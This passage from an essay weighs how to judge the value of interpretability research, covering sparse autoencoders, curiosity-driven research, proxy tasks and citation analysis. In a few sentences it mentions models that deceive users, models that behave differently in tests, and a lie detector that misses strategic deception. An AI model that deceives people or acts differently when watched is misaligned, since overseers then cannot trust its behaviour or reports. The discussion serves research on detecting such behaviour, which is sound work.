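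On its own, the paper scores low on concreteness. Its abstract includes the hope that the method will make models more transparent and easier to steer, but no recommended decision for anyone outside interpretability. The paper also scores low on validation, because it reports comparisons only with other ways of breaking down a model's activity. A highly cited paper can therefore score near the bottom of both scales.

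In later work, the method for comparing datasets is concrete and has been validated against language models, which an analyst would otherwise use. The hope for steering has less support, given the results from AxBench.

Even the successful uses don't show that this paper changed a decision. Anthropic published its own work on sparse autoencoders in the same year as the preprint, so people would probably have had the method without Huben and colleagues. It is especially hard to judge what would have happened without a founding paper. The test also gives little information about the value of exploratory research, which Orgad and colleagues consider essential.

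### Curiosity, feedback and cost

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, defends research with no application in view (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). He compares interpretability to the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who by 1600 had a useful trade in spectacle lenses. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope and showed Venice's senators ships still far out at sea. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter.

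Bau concludes that researchers should keep asking what it means to think, even when the answer has no application. But a reader objected that Galileo was already trying to settle whether the Earth orbits the Sun, and Bau agreed and revised his text. The revised Galileo story supports curiosity about important problems, which few people oppose. It is also a single famous success, so it doesn't show how often such research leads nowhere.

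Nanda and colleagues think researchers should choose problems that give practical feedback. They begin with a goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests, and choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that should show progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to limit this to two weeks before looking for a task that could check the result.

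A proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers who think they know why a model deceives a user can test their explanation by predicting which small change to the prompt will stop the deception. Nanda and colleagues cite their own work on sparse autoencoders as a warning, and believe they would have made much faster progress if they had measured it with proxy tasks.

The argument depends partly on wanting research to pay off within about ten years, as Nanda and colleagues do. They acknowledge that people who expect slower progress in AI may not share that urgency. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, made the same objection that Ngo had made to Segerie, that nobody could have foreseen the uses of some breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's. Proxy tasks can also be misleading. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that gets a perfect score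 by recognising models that openly admit to lying, but misses strategic deception.

Nanda has warned that a true insight is not necessarily useful. Conversely, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that tools that describe a model's internal activity in words can be useful without giving a true explanation. If an evaluator acted on an invented description, that would count as the highest level of use, even though the reason for acting was bad.

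Other sceptics accept that interpretability has uses but doubt that they justify the investment. Barez and colleagues list opportunity cost among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, and Nanda's team moved away from sparse autoencoders for a similar reason. An autoencoder that helps auditors find one extra flaw is useful, but it is a poor investment if more realistic tests would have found three for the same money.

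The linear probes that beat autoencoders at Google DeepMind are also interpretability tools, so that result supports moving effort within interpretability. Segerie and Hendrycks want effort to move out of interpretability, and justifying that would require comparing it with other kinds of safety research.

### Which disputes citation data could settle

Citation data are most useful in disputes about how much attention a line of research receives. For example, an analyst could count citations to sparse autoencoder papers each year, separate the critical ones, and see whether interest outside interpretability fell after the negative results of 2025.

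Citation and uptake analyses could also inform the disagreement between Bau and Nanda if they followed older research for long enough. An analyst could collect papers from the 1990s on sparse coding and ask readers who don't know what happened later to mark which ones had a practical goal. The analyst could then compare how often other fields relied on each kind, and count how many papers were first used outside their field more than ten years after publication. Research on modern language models is too recent for such a study, and sparse coding may not be a good guide to it.

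| Dispute | What citation data could show | What they could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Do other fields use sparse autoencoders? | How often published work does, if someone reads the citations | Unpublished use inside companies |
| Are sparse autoencoders better than simpler methods? | Where to find the comparisons | The answer, which requires tests on the same task |
| Does curiosity-driven research pay off? | How often, and how late, other fields rely on it | Whether the same results would have come from research with a practical goal |
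| Do proxy tasks lead to better research? | Whether teams that adopt them gain more outside use | Whether the tasks caused the gain, since those teams may differ in other ways |
| Is interpretability worth its cost? | How outside use compares with that of other fields | What the same people and money would have achieved elsewhere |
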